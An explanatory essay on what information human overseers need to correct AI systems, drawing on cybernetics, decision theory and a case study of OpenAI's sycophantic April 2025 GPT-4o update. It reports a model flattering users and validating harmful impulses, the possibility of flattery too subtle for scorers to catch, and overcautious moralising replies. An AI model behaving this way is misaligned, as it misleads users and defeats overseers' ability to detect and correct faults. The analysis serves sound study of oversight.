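# Do human overseers of AI systems have the information they need to correct them?

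## What an overseer must know to correct an AI system

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of an AI system as deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using the system for a specific task. This involves monitoring what the system does and intervening when professional judgement, agreed criteria or the law requires it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. An overseer is any person or body whose job is to notice and correct faults in an AI system. Examples include a radiologist who fixes one AI-written report, a developer who watches for a slow decline in quality over thousands of reports, and a compliance officer who orders the hospital to have the model retrained.

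Overseers work from signals about an AI system, ranging from a single test score to a complete log of its actions, and rarely see the system itself. Whether they can correct a fault depends on the information in those signals and on the remedies available to them.

### From a system's state to a remedy

A fault begins in the state of the system, meaning its internal settings, its instructions, the data passing through it and the people it serves. Measurement turns part of that state into a signal. The overseer uses the signal to judge what is wrong, and that judgement leads to a remedy, which changes the state. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same loop as sensing, decision-making and intervention.

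Information can be lost at any link. Chin and colleagues point out that sensing fails when measurements are distorted, too coarse or too late. In his 1956 textbook *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, the psychiatrist Ross Ashby gives the example of a railway signalman in fog. The signalman knows there is fog, but he doesn't know where the trains are, which he needs to know to set the signals.

The step from signal to judgement can fail even when the evidence is within reach. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a study of 36 people overseeing AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. The participants ran tests and inspected the agents' code, but they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence stayed flat from task to task while their success at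 finding defects varied widely, so their confidence did not indicate whether they had looked in the right place. The last step, from judgement to remedy, can also fail. For example, a hospital may know exactly which scans a vendor's model misreads but have no way to change the model.

To correct an AI system meaningfully, an overseer must complete four steps in time to matter: notice the fault, find its cause, choose a remedy that fits the cause, and confirm that the remedy worked. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) proposes a related idea, "correctability", which has three parts: people can observe and interpret the system's current condition, drift produces detectable signs, and the system responds to adjustment. Those are mostly properties of the system, and even a perfectly correctable system can stay broken if no overseer carries out the four steps.

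An overseer has to tell the causes of a fault apart when they call for different remedies. Many good regulators never identify causes. The thermostat in a water bath, another of Ashby's examples, gets no information about what cooled the water, such as a cold flask or an open door. It reacts only when the water cools, which works because more heat is the right response to every kind of cooling. The nearest equivalent for an AI system is going back to the previous version, which removes any fault that arrived with the new version, whatever the mechanism, but not a fault that both versions share.

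### Kinds of signal

Scores and ratings, such as the share of test questions a model answers correctly or the share of users who click a thumbs-up, are the most compact signals. They are low-dimensional metrics, meaning that they summarise a system's whole behaviour in one or a few numbers, and they are often proxies, measurable stand-ins for the quantity that matters. They make systems easy to compare, but the comparison can mislead. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy, working alone, differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%. An organisation that used accuracy to decide how many reviewers to hire would have missed that one system needed about a third more review than the other.

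Transcripts and logs record each step a system took, and sometimes the reasoning text a model wrote before acting. They contain far more detail than a score, which can make errors harder to find. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in a low-level command, while an operator who sees every command may miss the one that matters among hundreds. Even long logs can omit how events depend on one another. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* calls this "observability debt" when the missing dependencies are needed for a diagnosis, and suggests measuring it by how late people detect a fault and how often they blame the wrong step.

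Researchers read a model's internals with tools such as probes, which are simple classifiers trained to pick out a piece of information from the model's internal activity. These tools require access to the model itself, so an auditor who can only send inputs and read outputs cannot use them.

Institutional indicators, such as audit certificates, compliance filings and override rates, come from an organisation's procedures. The override rate is the share of an AI system's recommendations that human reviewers reject or change. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) describes three signals that an institution can collect as its experts work with an AI system: how well outputs score against policy and evidence, how often experts override them in each type of task, and what the experts replace them with. It ranks the replacements as the most valuable signal because they show what the experts preferred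 and why. The override rate alone is much less informative. A high rate suggests that experts and the system disagree, but a rate of 2% is consistent with both an excellent system with careful reviewers, which requires no action, and a poor system whose reviewers approve everything, which requires new reviewers or at least new working conditions.

### When a signal suffices

The override rate fails a test that applies to any signal. A signal is sufficient if, whenever different situations produce the same signal, one remedy is best in all of them. That remedy need not be the only good one in any of them.

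Two systems might each make 50 errors in 1,000 cases, with one system's errors spread evenly and the other's all falling in a group of 100 people.

| | Errors in the group of 100 | Errors among the other 900 | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered errors | 5 (5%) | 45 (5%) | 95% |
| Concentrated errors | 50 (50%) | 0 (0%) | 95% |

Scattered errors call for a general remedy, such as a second check on every case, whereas concentrated errors call for the operator to stop using the system on the affected group and find out what sets its members apart. Suppose an overseer knows that she has one of these two systems, with equal odds, and scores 1 for the right remedy and 0 for the wrong one. If she sees only accuracy, she sees 95% either way, so her expected score with either remedy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. Testing on a million cases would not raise her score, because it would only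 make the 95% figure more precise. If she sees the error rate per group, she sees either 5% or 50% for the smaller group, so she picks the right remedy every time and scores 1.

But the dashboard has to break errors down by the right trait. If the 100 people share a dialect and the dashboard splits errors by age, the two systems may again look identical, with a 5% error rate in every age band.

An overseer who sees only accuracy can also test whether errors are concentrated in one group by acting and then measuring again. Suppose the overseer suspects the group and suspends the system for those 100 people. If the errors were all in that group, accuracy on the remaining 900 rises to 100%. If they were spread evenly, 45 errors remain in 900 cases and accuracy stays at 95%. The fourth step of correction, confirming that the remedy worked, then provides the diagnosis that the original accuracy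 figure could not. But this trial and error may deprive 100 people of a service for no reason, and it works only if the overseer already suspects the right group.

Whether an overseer has enough information depends on the available remedies as much as on the information itself. The management theorist Stafford Beer observed in *The Viable System Model* (1989) that psychiatrists have a vast number of names for mental illnesses but only a handful of treatments, so finer naming does nothing to help manage the illness. Schwaninger and Ott, in *What is variety engineering and why do we need it?*, use the example of a light bulb. A person reading a book cares about two states, on and off, but an electrician needs to distinguish at least three, because a bulb that is off may be intact or broken. Similarly, if a regulator's only power is to withdraw systems with accuracy below 96%, then accuracy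 is all the regulator needs to know. Anyone who objects that a metric is too crude should be able to name a remedy that a finer metric would make possible.

Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, applies a similar test to the logs of AI agents. An overseer can answer a yes-or-no question from a record only if the record's contents determine the answer. For example, one agent in a company reads confidential documents about a deal, and another sends a message to the trading desk. The company permits both actions. The overseer needs to know whether anything from the documents reached the message, but a plain log of actions looks the same either way. The log would also have to show the type of data involved and its path from source to message. Making the log tamper-proof would not add this information. Janssen predicts diminishing returns from adding more entries of the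 same kind, and has designed an experiment with three expert panels to test the criterion, but there are no results yet.

### Comparing signals

An overseer seldom knows in advance every decision a signal will be used for, so it would be useful to know when one signal is better than another for all of them. The statistician David Blackwell answered this question for experiments with finitely many outcomes in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), and removed that restriction in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953).

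Suppose someone can produce signal B from signal A without looking at the system again, by averaging, rounding, deleting entries or adding random noise. B is then called a garbling of A. In the notation of *Multi-agent decision making* (2026), lightly simplified, this means that

P(b | state) = Σₐ κ(a, b) · P(a | state),

where κ(a, b) is the probability of turning reading a into reading b. The important thing is that κ does not depend on the state. Whoever does the garbling knows nothing about the system beyond what A shows.

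Blackwell showed that B is a garbling of A exactly when every rational decision-maker, whatever their prior beliefs and stakes, does at least as well with A as with B. One direction holds because anyone who has A can produce B from it and act on that. For the other, *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) proves that if B is not a garbling of A, B is strictly better for some decision. Overall accuracy is a garbling of the group error rates, since it is one minus their average weighted by group size. So an ideal overseer never does worse with the group rates than with overall accuracy.

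Many pairs of signals have no such ranking, since Blackwell's ordering is only partial, as *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes. For example, a table of errors by age and a table of errors by dialect generally can't be computed from each other, so each will be better for some decision. This is a reason for caution about discarding data, because a signal that can't be rebuilt from the rest would help with some decision, though perhaps not one the overseer will ever need to make.

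Information theory has a companion result, the data-processing inequality. The mutual information I(X; Y) between a state X and a signal Y measures how much seeing Y reduces uncertainty about X. If a summary Z comes from Y alone, then I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y), so summarising cannot add information about X. In the example, the overseer has one bit of uncertainty because the two possible systems are equally likely. The group error rates supply the whole bit, and overall accuracy supplies none of it. However long or fluent, a language model's report on the 95% figure could help the overseer tell the systems apart only if it drew on another source.

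Both results assume a reader who takes in everything without effort and draws the right conclusion. People don't read that way, and a one-page summary may well help a tired reviewer more than a log of 10,000 lines. The number of bits in a log also doesn't measure its usefulness, because a log full of millisecond timestamps can carry a great deal of information about a system but none that bears on the remedy.

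### Ashby's law and the limits of attention

Some people worry that AI systems do too many different things for any human overseer to keep up, whatever signals the overseer receives. They often appeal to Ashby's law of requisite variety, where "variety" means the number of distinguishable states or actions, usually measured on a logarithmic scale.

*An Introduction to Cybernetics* derives the law from a game played on a table. A disturbance picks a row, the regulator responds by picking a column, and the cell where they meet is the outcome. Assume that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so that a regulator who always makes the same response gets a different outcome for each disturbance. With nine disturbances and three responses, the best possible regulator still faces at least 9/3 = 3 different outcomes. In logarithms,

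V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses).

Under Ashby's law of requisite variety, a regulator can reduce the variety of outcomes only by varying its responses. A photographer with twenty subjects that differ in light and distance needs a camera with at least twenty settings to get uniform negatives. Ashby also restates the law in terms of communication, saying that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel for information. Having many possible responses is no use to someone who lacks the information to choose among them.

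Recent writing on AI draws strong conclusions from the law of requisite variety. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) states the law as "a regulator with fewer states than its environment cannot neutralise all disturbances", and *On Controllability of AI* (2020) had already raised it in discussing whether people can control AI at all. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) makes the strongest claim. It argues that the variety of agents' behaviour grows combinatorially with the number of agents and tools while human cognitive variety is fixed, so unaided human oversight "fails mathematically, not managerially".

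Telukunta and colleagues require that H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A | O), where H is entropy, a measure of variety that takes probabilities into account, A is the agents' behaviour and O is the oversight system. This condition cannot show that human oversight falls short, because every oversight arrangement satisfies it, including useless ones. The right-hand side is the mutual information between A and O, which can never exceed the entropy of either variable. For example, if an overseer approves everything, their decisions have zero entropy and carry no information about the agents' behaviour, so both sides are zero and the condition holds.

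The premise about growing variety is also weak, because it counts all behaviour, while the law concerns only the variety that affects the outcome. A coding agent can write the same function in thousands of acceptable ways, and an overseer does not need to match any of them. Ashby allowed for this. If each outcome may appear k times in a column of his table, the lower bound on the variety of outcomes, measured in logarithms, falls by a further log k. With nine disturbances, three responses and k = 3, the minimum drops from three outcomes to one, which is perfect regulation. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* states that the popular version, in which the controller needs at least as much variety as the disturbances, "does not hold in general". A bacterium copes with a complicated world of food and poisons using two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement.

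Even where the imbalance is real, people can change it. Beer noted that the problem would be daunting if all states were equally likely, which they are not, and that a manager can reduce the greater variety, amplify the lesser, or do both. Schwaninger and Ott describe an idealised factory that takes clean water from upstream and discharges waste downstream. A regulator could try to police every possible discharge, or it could have the factory swap the two pipes. The factory would then take in its own waste, so its managers would have a strong reason to keep it clean. Limiting an AI agent's permissions has a similar effect. If an agent cannot send data outside the company, its overseer no longer has to watch for a whole class of leaks. Telukunta and colleagues accept all this. Their next inequality multiplies human variety by a gain G, supplied by automated triage, summaries and rules for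 passing on only the exceptions. Their claim therefore depends almost entirely on the overseer being unaided, and it amounts to a design requirement for oversight.

The pessimistic reading is partly right. Ashby wrote that if a regulator's channel capacity is fixed, there is an absolute limit to what it can regulate, however anyone rearranges it, and it has to choose what to neglect. To work within this limit, he stressed discovering constraints, which are regularities that keep disturbances from varying as much as they seem to. Janssen makes a similarly modest use of the law, presenting it as an application rather than a proof, to argue that an audit at a single point in time is the wrong kind of check on agents that keep producing new behaviour.

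The formula for the gain G leaves out the information lost in filtering. Triage and summaries can remove information but can't add any. A filter that passes one case in 100 to a human reviewer is a good filter if the other 99 need no action. But if it also removes the group each person belongs to, the reviewer has less to review and can do no better than chance at telling scattered errors from concentrated ones. A good filter merges states that share a remedy and keeps the others separate, which is the sufficiency test again, so its designer must already know a fair amount about what can go wrong.

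### Time, skill and authority

A sufficient signal makes it possible to work out the right remedy, but someone still has to carry it out. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a reviewer needs not only good evidence but also enough time to study it, the power to step in, and some way to change the outcome. Without these, approval becomes little more than a formality. Gaube and colleagues add knowledge, skill and motivation, and warn that badly designed oversight can leave people responsible for preventing harm without the power to do so.

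*Signals in the Noise* (2026) recounts how military officers approved the outputs of AI-assisted targeting systems in as little as twenty seconds. They used that time mainly to confirm a demographic characteristic, and did not examine how the system had classified the target. The officers lacked both time and an understanding of the classification logic, but even with better information, they probably could not have done much in twenty seconds.

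*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes that agents can act faster, and on a larger scale, than people can follow, and that emergency switches and rollbacks may not help once an agent has done something irreversible. An overseer who waits for visible harm is like the thermostat, which gets information about disturbances only through the errors they cause. Ashby showed that such a regulator can never be perfect, because the better it works, the less information it gets. He thought this was tolerable where harm comes gradually, because small errors then give warning of large ones, just as an animal can feel thirst long before it dies of it. An overseer can correct a chatbot that becomes slightly less accurate every week after seeing its early errors, but if an agent might delete the only copy of a customer's database, its overseer needs the information before the command runs.

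## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because the new version was sycophantic: it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had tested the update in several ways before release, and almost every result was favourable.

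### What changed in training

OpenAI makes updates like this by testing many small changes separately and then combining them. The last stage of training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The reward signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety, whether users like the reply, and how well it fits the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave.

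The April update changed how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, including by adding a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's account gives no weights, but invented numbers can show how this can happen. Suppose the primary reward gives a candid reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs reward gives them 0.5 and 0.8. Suppose also that two separate changes each move 30% of the total weight from the primary reward to the thumbs reward.

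| Changes made | Weight on primary reward | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Either one | 70% | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Both | 40% | 0.70 | 0.72 |

An engineer who tests either change alone finds that the candid reply still scores well above the flattering one. With both changes, the flattering reply scores higher, and even a small lead can matter because training keeps pushing the model towards higher-scoring replies.

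Thumbs ratings may favour flattery partly because of who gives them. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, suggests that people click thumbs-down in frustration, which makes it a fairly clear signal, but that it is much less obvious who clicks thumbs-up and why. He also quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. Someone who has described their own business plan, for example, has a stake in hearing that it is good. Using other raters may not be enough. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites a 2023 study by Anthropic, a rival developer, in which models of human preference often scored well-written flattery above more accurate replies.

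### The signals before release

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, covered maths, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. None of the evaluations used to approve releases tracked sycophancy, even though the Model Spec discourages it. The safety evaluations that could block a launch focused mostly on malicious users, but flattery mainly harms users who aren't malicious. A sycophancy test was feasible. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, points out that Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

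The next signal came from A/B tests, in which a company gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers made many versions of the update and tested the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety on users. One version, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back the next day. But a more useful model and a more flattering one can both produce this result, and they call for opposite decisions, so the A/B result was not enough to decide whether to release HH.

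OpenAI used the thumbs data both as a reward in training and as one of the metrics in the A/B tests. A model that has learned to get thumbs-ups will tend to do well on a test that counts them, whether it gets them by helping people or by praising them. That metric therefore gave little independent evidence that the training had worked as intended.

Finally, OpenAI had experts talk to the model at length, which it calls "vibe checks". Some of them said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI says that they did not explicitly flag sycophancy in this testing and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found HH too eager to prolong conversations and validate users, and had set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. The two accounts differ on whether some testers had identified sycophancy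 or had only noticed that something was off.

### Release and withdrawal

The update had good scores, but a few experts had a bad feeling about it, so OpenAI had to decide whether to hold it back. OpenAI released it because the users who had tried it liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI's decision to release the update was partly understandable. Lambert notes that models which feel odd are common, that it can be very hard to work out what is wrong with them, and that researchers are used to trusting what they can measure. OpenAI also doesn't say in its account how often its testers had raised false alarms. But the number of favourable scores should have counted for little against a tester's dislike of the model's manner, because even a hundred tests of maths and coding carry almost no information about manner. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*,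 thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake in the episode was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the experts.

Users noticed the fault straight away. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it was convinced that something was wrong. That night it edited the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation), which quickly reduced the harm. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

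OpenAI did not need a full diagnosis to roll back the update. Its teams were still examining what had gone into HH on that Monday, when they found that training had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. But a rollback leaves any fault that both versions share, as happened here. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because a version from before March would have been worse at maths, science and coding. The rollback removed the most obvious flattery, but removing the rest required changes to training.

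### Where the information was lost

The simplest gap in OpenAI's information came from not testing for sycophancy when approving releases. OpenAI knew sycophancy was a risk, had listed it in the Model Spec as something to avoid, and was researching related problems, but had not made any of this part of its approval process. A sycophancy test could have filled the gap without any new kind of data about users.

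A second loss came from using short-term approval as a proxy for long-term benefit. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* says that the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. Users rate a reply moments after reading it, but someone who quits a job on a chatbot's encouragement may need months to find out whether the advice was good. Collecting more ratings would not solve this problem, but following users over time might. OpenAI had already tried that with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in a month-long study of 981 people. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, so a metric based on how many users return each day can count some of the worst-off users as successes. The study doesn't show that heavy use harmed them, since unhappy people may talk to a chatbot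 more.

Average ratings also made it hard to see who was being harmed. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in April 2025, all with the same default personality. After a later release, OpenAI sampled conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, an A/B test with 100,000 users would include about 70 such people. If all of them went from satisfied to dissatisfied, overall approval would fall by only 0.07 percentage points, too little to notice. Looking at their ratings separately might not help either, because a person whose delusions the chatbot confirms may rate it highly, so an overseer needs a measure other than approval for this group.

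Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases can't be attributed to HH in particular, which was in use for only a few days, but they are a kind of harm that the metrics missed. At the time, OpenAI's investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and the company did not yet search conversations for signs of distress.

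So at least some of the needed information existed, but in a form that carried less weight. Besides the testers' comments, Altman and other leaders had received a wave of strange emails in March from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. Emails like these can show that a problem exists and help overseers decide what to measure, but they can't show how common it is, because the people who write them are not a random sample.

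### What happens when an objective leaves something out

The April update was a single accident, but a mathematical model gives reason to expect similar trouble whenever an objective covers only part of what people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a human who can change the world only through a robot. The world has L attributes, and the human's utility U rises with each of them. The robot's objective, the proxy, rises with each of the J attributes it includes, where J < L. Resources are limited, so a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C rises with every attribute. The robot keeps changing the world until the proxy approaches its highest possible value.

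If this process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could lower a missing attribute slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy, so the state would not be final.

This may be harmless if the minimum is tolerable. But a further theorem shows that optimising any incomplete proxy eventually drives utility below any given level if two conditions hold. A missing attribute must be able to fall far enough, and for every level of utility u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u must be compact. Compactness roughly means that a large enough change in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u. If the set is not compact for some u, there are incomplete proxies for which this harm is not guaranteed. Given some technical assumptions, the sets are compact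 if returns diminish, so that each further unit of resources spent on an attribute brings less utility as the attribute grows, with the gain shrinking towards zero.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, so true value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy because those are easier to measure. The states below use illustrative round numbers that fit this set-up.

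| State | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Early | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the proxy and true value rise together, because the system starts with too little revenue and engagement. Then true value falls while the proxy keeps rising. The last step adds 0.14 to the proxy and subtracts 1.86 from true value. An overseer who sees only the proxy sees improvement throughout and can't tell when to stop. The damage is limited in this example because diversity and well-being can't fall below zero.

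*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) relates work on misspecified rewards to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure, such as a benchmark score, tends to diverge from the goal once people optimise it. The paper's result concerns optimisation carried to its limit, so it doesn't predict how soon harm begins in a real training run. It also assumes that the proxy omits something entirely, whereas OpenAI's primary reward did discourage flattery, but too weakly. The result better describes how OpenAI chose which version of GPT-4o to release. Picking the candidate with the best test scores and user approval is also a form of optimisation, and those criteria did omit flattery. There was also a real trade-off between pleasing users and being honest, since a reply can't both praise a bad business plan and warn against it.

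Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two remedies can work. One is to limit the robot's impact by making it hold every attribute the proxy omits at its starting value. With a suitable proxy, any gain in the proxy is then a gain in true value. In the table, however, this rule would also prevent all improvement, because the starting state uses the whole budget and only diversity and well-being, which the rule holds fixed, could free up any of it. The rule is also hard to apply, since the robot must protect a large set of attributes that nobody has listed.

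The other remedy is to update the proxy along the way. At regular intervals the human looks at the state of the world and either gives the robot a new proxy or switches it off. If the robot may be wasteful, nothing better than switching it off at once is guaranteed to be safe, because it might wreck an omitted attribute for a negligible gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which takes from omitted attributes only to benefit those in the proxy. They define an attribute's sensitivity as

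(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ),

which is roughly how much utility a unit of resources buys when spent on that attribute. If the proxy contains the attributes with the highest sensitivity, a small enough improvement in the proxy is a real improvement.

In the example, sensitivity is 1/(2sᵢ). At the start it is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for the other two attributes, so the designers have chosen the right proxy. Once all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and the human should stop the robot. By the late state the figures have swapped, so the old proxy contains the wrong attributes. The human can take many safe steps in a row as long as the robot doesn't change the world much between checks. If the human combines both remedies and uses a proxy made up of the most and least sensitive attributes at each step, the process converges on the best possible state, which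 has a true value of 20 here.

But to update the proxy correctly, the human has to see all the attributes, including those the proxy leaves out, and know how much each matters at that moment. An overseer whose only signal is the proxy can't do this. OpenAI was able to change course in April because users complained about a problem that its metrics hadn't shown.

### Measuring flattery after the rollback

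OpenAI promised to consider blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. Experts told Fortune (2025) that there was no easy fix and that a full solution would require larger changes to how companies develop and train models.

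OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, to be less sycophantic. It scored replies for sycophancy in conversations resembling real use and used the score as a reward signal. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the sycophancy score on a fixed set of messages fell from 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic replies became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

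This adds a missing attribute to the proxy, but the new attribute is itself a proxy. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, warns that training against flattery people can recognise may teach a model to flatter in ways they don't notice. The A/B figures offer some reassurance because they come from ordinary conversations rather than a fixed test set. But they don't rule out subtler flattery, because a scorer that fails to recognise it would report a fall in flattery in both settings.

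OpenAI also began to measure harms that approval ratings miss. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025) described an update made with the help of more than 170 mental health experts and introduced a test set for emotional reliance on the chatbot. By mid-2026 the company was also replaying past conversations with new models before release to see how they would respond in realistic settings. It analysed about 1.3 million conversations this way, after removing identifying details. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that when the frequency of a behaviour later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method had predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. The method is well suited to finding flattery in individual replies, but less suited to finding effects that build up over weeks, because the users' messages were written in reply to an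 older model.

*Automated Behavioral Audit* describes how Anthropic tests for many kinds of behaviour at once. One model plays out about 2,300 simulated scenarios with the model under test, and another scores the results on roughly 30 dimensions. Separate scores matter because reducing flattery can make a model needlessly harsh, which a sycophancy score alone would not show. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than its predecessor but slightly more prone to "wet blanket" replies, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising.

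OpenAI's 2026 tests also use simulated users, who hold long conversations with a model about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, on all three topics. These tests measure the harms reported in 2025 more directly than thumbs-up ratings do, but they don't measure flattery itself, since a model can flatter people without making them dependent on it.

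The signals can still conflict. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report for an August update, has no section on sycophancy but includes the simulated conversations. The share of acceptable replies about self-harm fell from 96.7% for the previous default model to 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant decline. Online tests with real users showed no increase in undesirable replies, and OpenAI released the model while it continued to investigate the discrepancy. OpenAI had again given more weight to a favourable online result than to a warning from another source. But these online tests measured the harmful behaviour itself rather than whether users were pleased, so they were a much better reason to release the model, provided that they included enough vulnerable people to detect a rare harm.

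## Benchmark scores and capability indices

When test results conflict, as they did for GPT-5.6, someone has to decide how much weight to give each one. A composite index combines many results into one number under a rule that sets those weights in advance. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, for example, puts many benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) on a single scale so that people can compare models over time. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes its graph, which draws on more than 40 benchmarks, as an attempt to represent all of AI progress.

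### From many tests to one number

The simplest index is an average, but an average is only fair if every model takes every test. Epoch AI, a research organisation, instead fits a curve to the scores:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. If α is 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%, and a model one unit above it scores 73%. Epoch AI fits these values to all the available scores at once, so it can compare models that took different tests. But each model gets only one value of C, so any strength or weakness specific to certain benchmarks counts as error.

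Principal component analysis (PCA) can show how much a single number leaves out of a table of test scores. It subtracts each test's average, then finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most, called the first component. The second component is the combination on which they differ most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. In the invented scores below, "candour" is the percentage of cases in which a model admits its own mistake.

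| Model | Maths | Coding | Candour | First component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 47 | 43 | 65 | −21.2 |
| B | 53 | 57 | 55 | −7.1 |
| C | 63 | 67 | 55 | 7.1 |
| D | 77 | 73 | 65 | 21.2 |

The average score on each test is 60. The first component weights maths and coding equally, gives candour no weight, and accounts for 88% of the variation (1,000 of the 1,132 points in the sum of squared differences from the test averages). Analysts often rescale the tests first so that each has the same spread, which lowers the share to 65% but still gives candour no weight. A new model with C's scores in maths and coding but a candour score of 20 would get the same first-component score as C, even though its low candour would be a serious fault for its developers to fix.

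Principal component analysis ranks combinations of tests by how much models differ on them, which may have little to do with how much those combinations matter to an overseer.

### How far one axis goes

Benchmark scores fall largely along one axis. In *Observational Scaling Laws*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) ran principal component analysis on standard benchmark results for dozens of public language models. The first component captured about 80% of the variation, and the first three together captured about 97%.

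These shares depend on which models are in the sample. If the models range from tiny to very large, differences in overall capability outweigh all others, just as age would dominate a comparison of the reading, arithmetic and drawing skills of children between 4 and 14. An overseer usually compares similar models, such as this month's version and last month's, and overall capability may account for a smaller share of the differences between those.

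Leading models also differ along a second axis. Burnham (2025), in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, applied PCA to Epoch AI's data and found a second component that separated models good at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and maths from models with the opposite profile. The title refers to Anthropic's Claude models, which stood out on this component. In a smaller example from Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Pro (Jun 2025)*, an Anthropic model from May 2025 has an index score of 143 and an OpenAI model from April 2025 has 147, but the Anthropic model leads by 9% to 7% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles. That gap may be noise. The index compares models' overall level and can't predict which of two models with similar scores will do better on a particular task.

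If general capability explains most test scores, it may also explain scores on safety tests. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Safetywashing* by measuring how strongly each safety benchmark correlated with a capability score. This score was the first component of models' results on capability benchmarks, and it captured about 75% of the variation in those results. The correlation was about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. A developer could therefore raise its TruthfulQA score just by making a more capable model, and present this as progress on safety.

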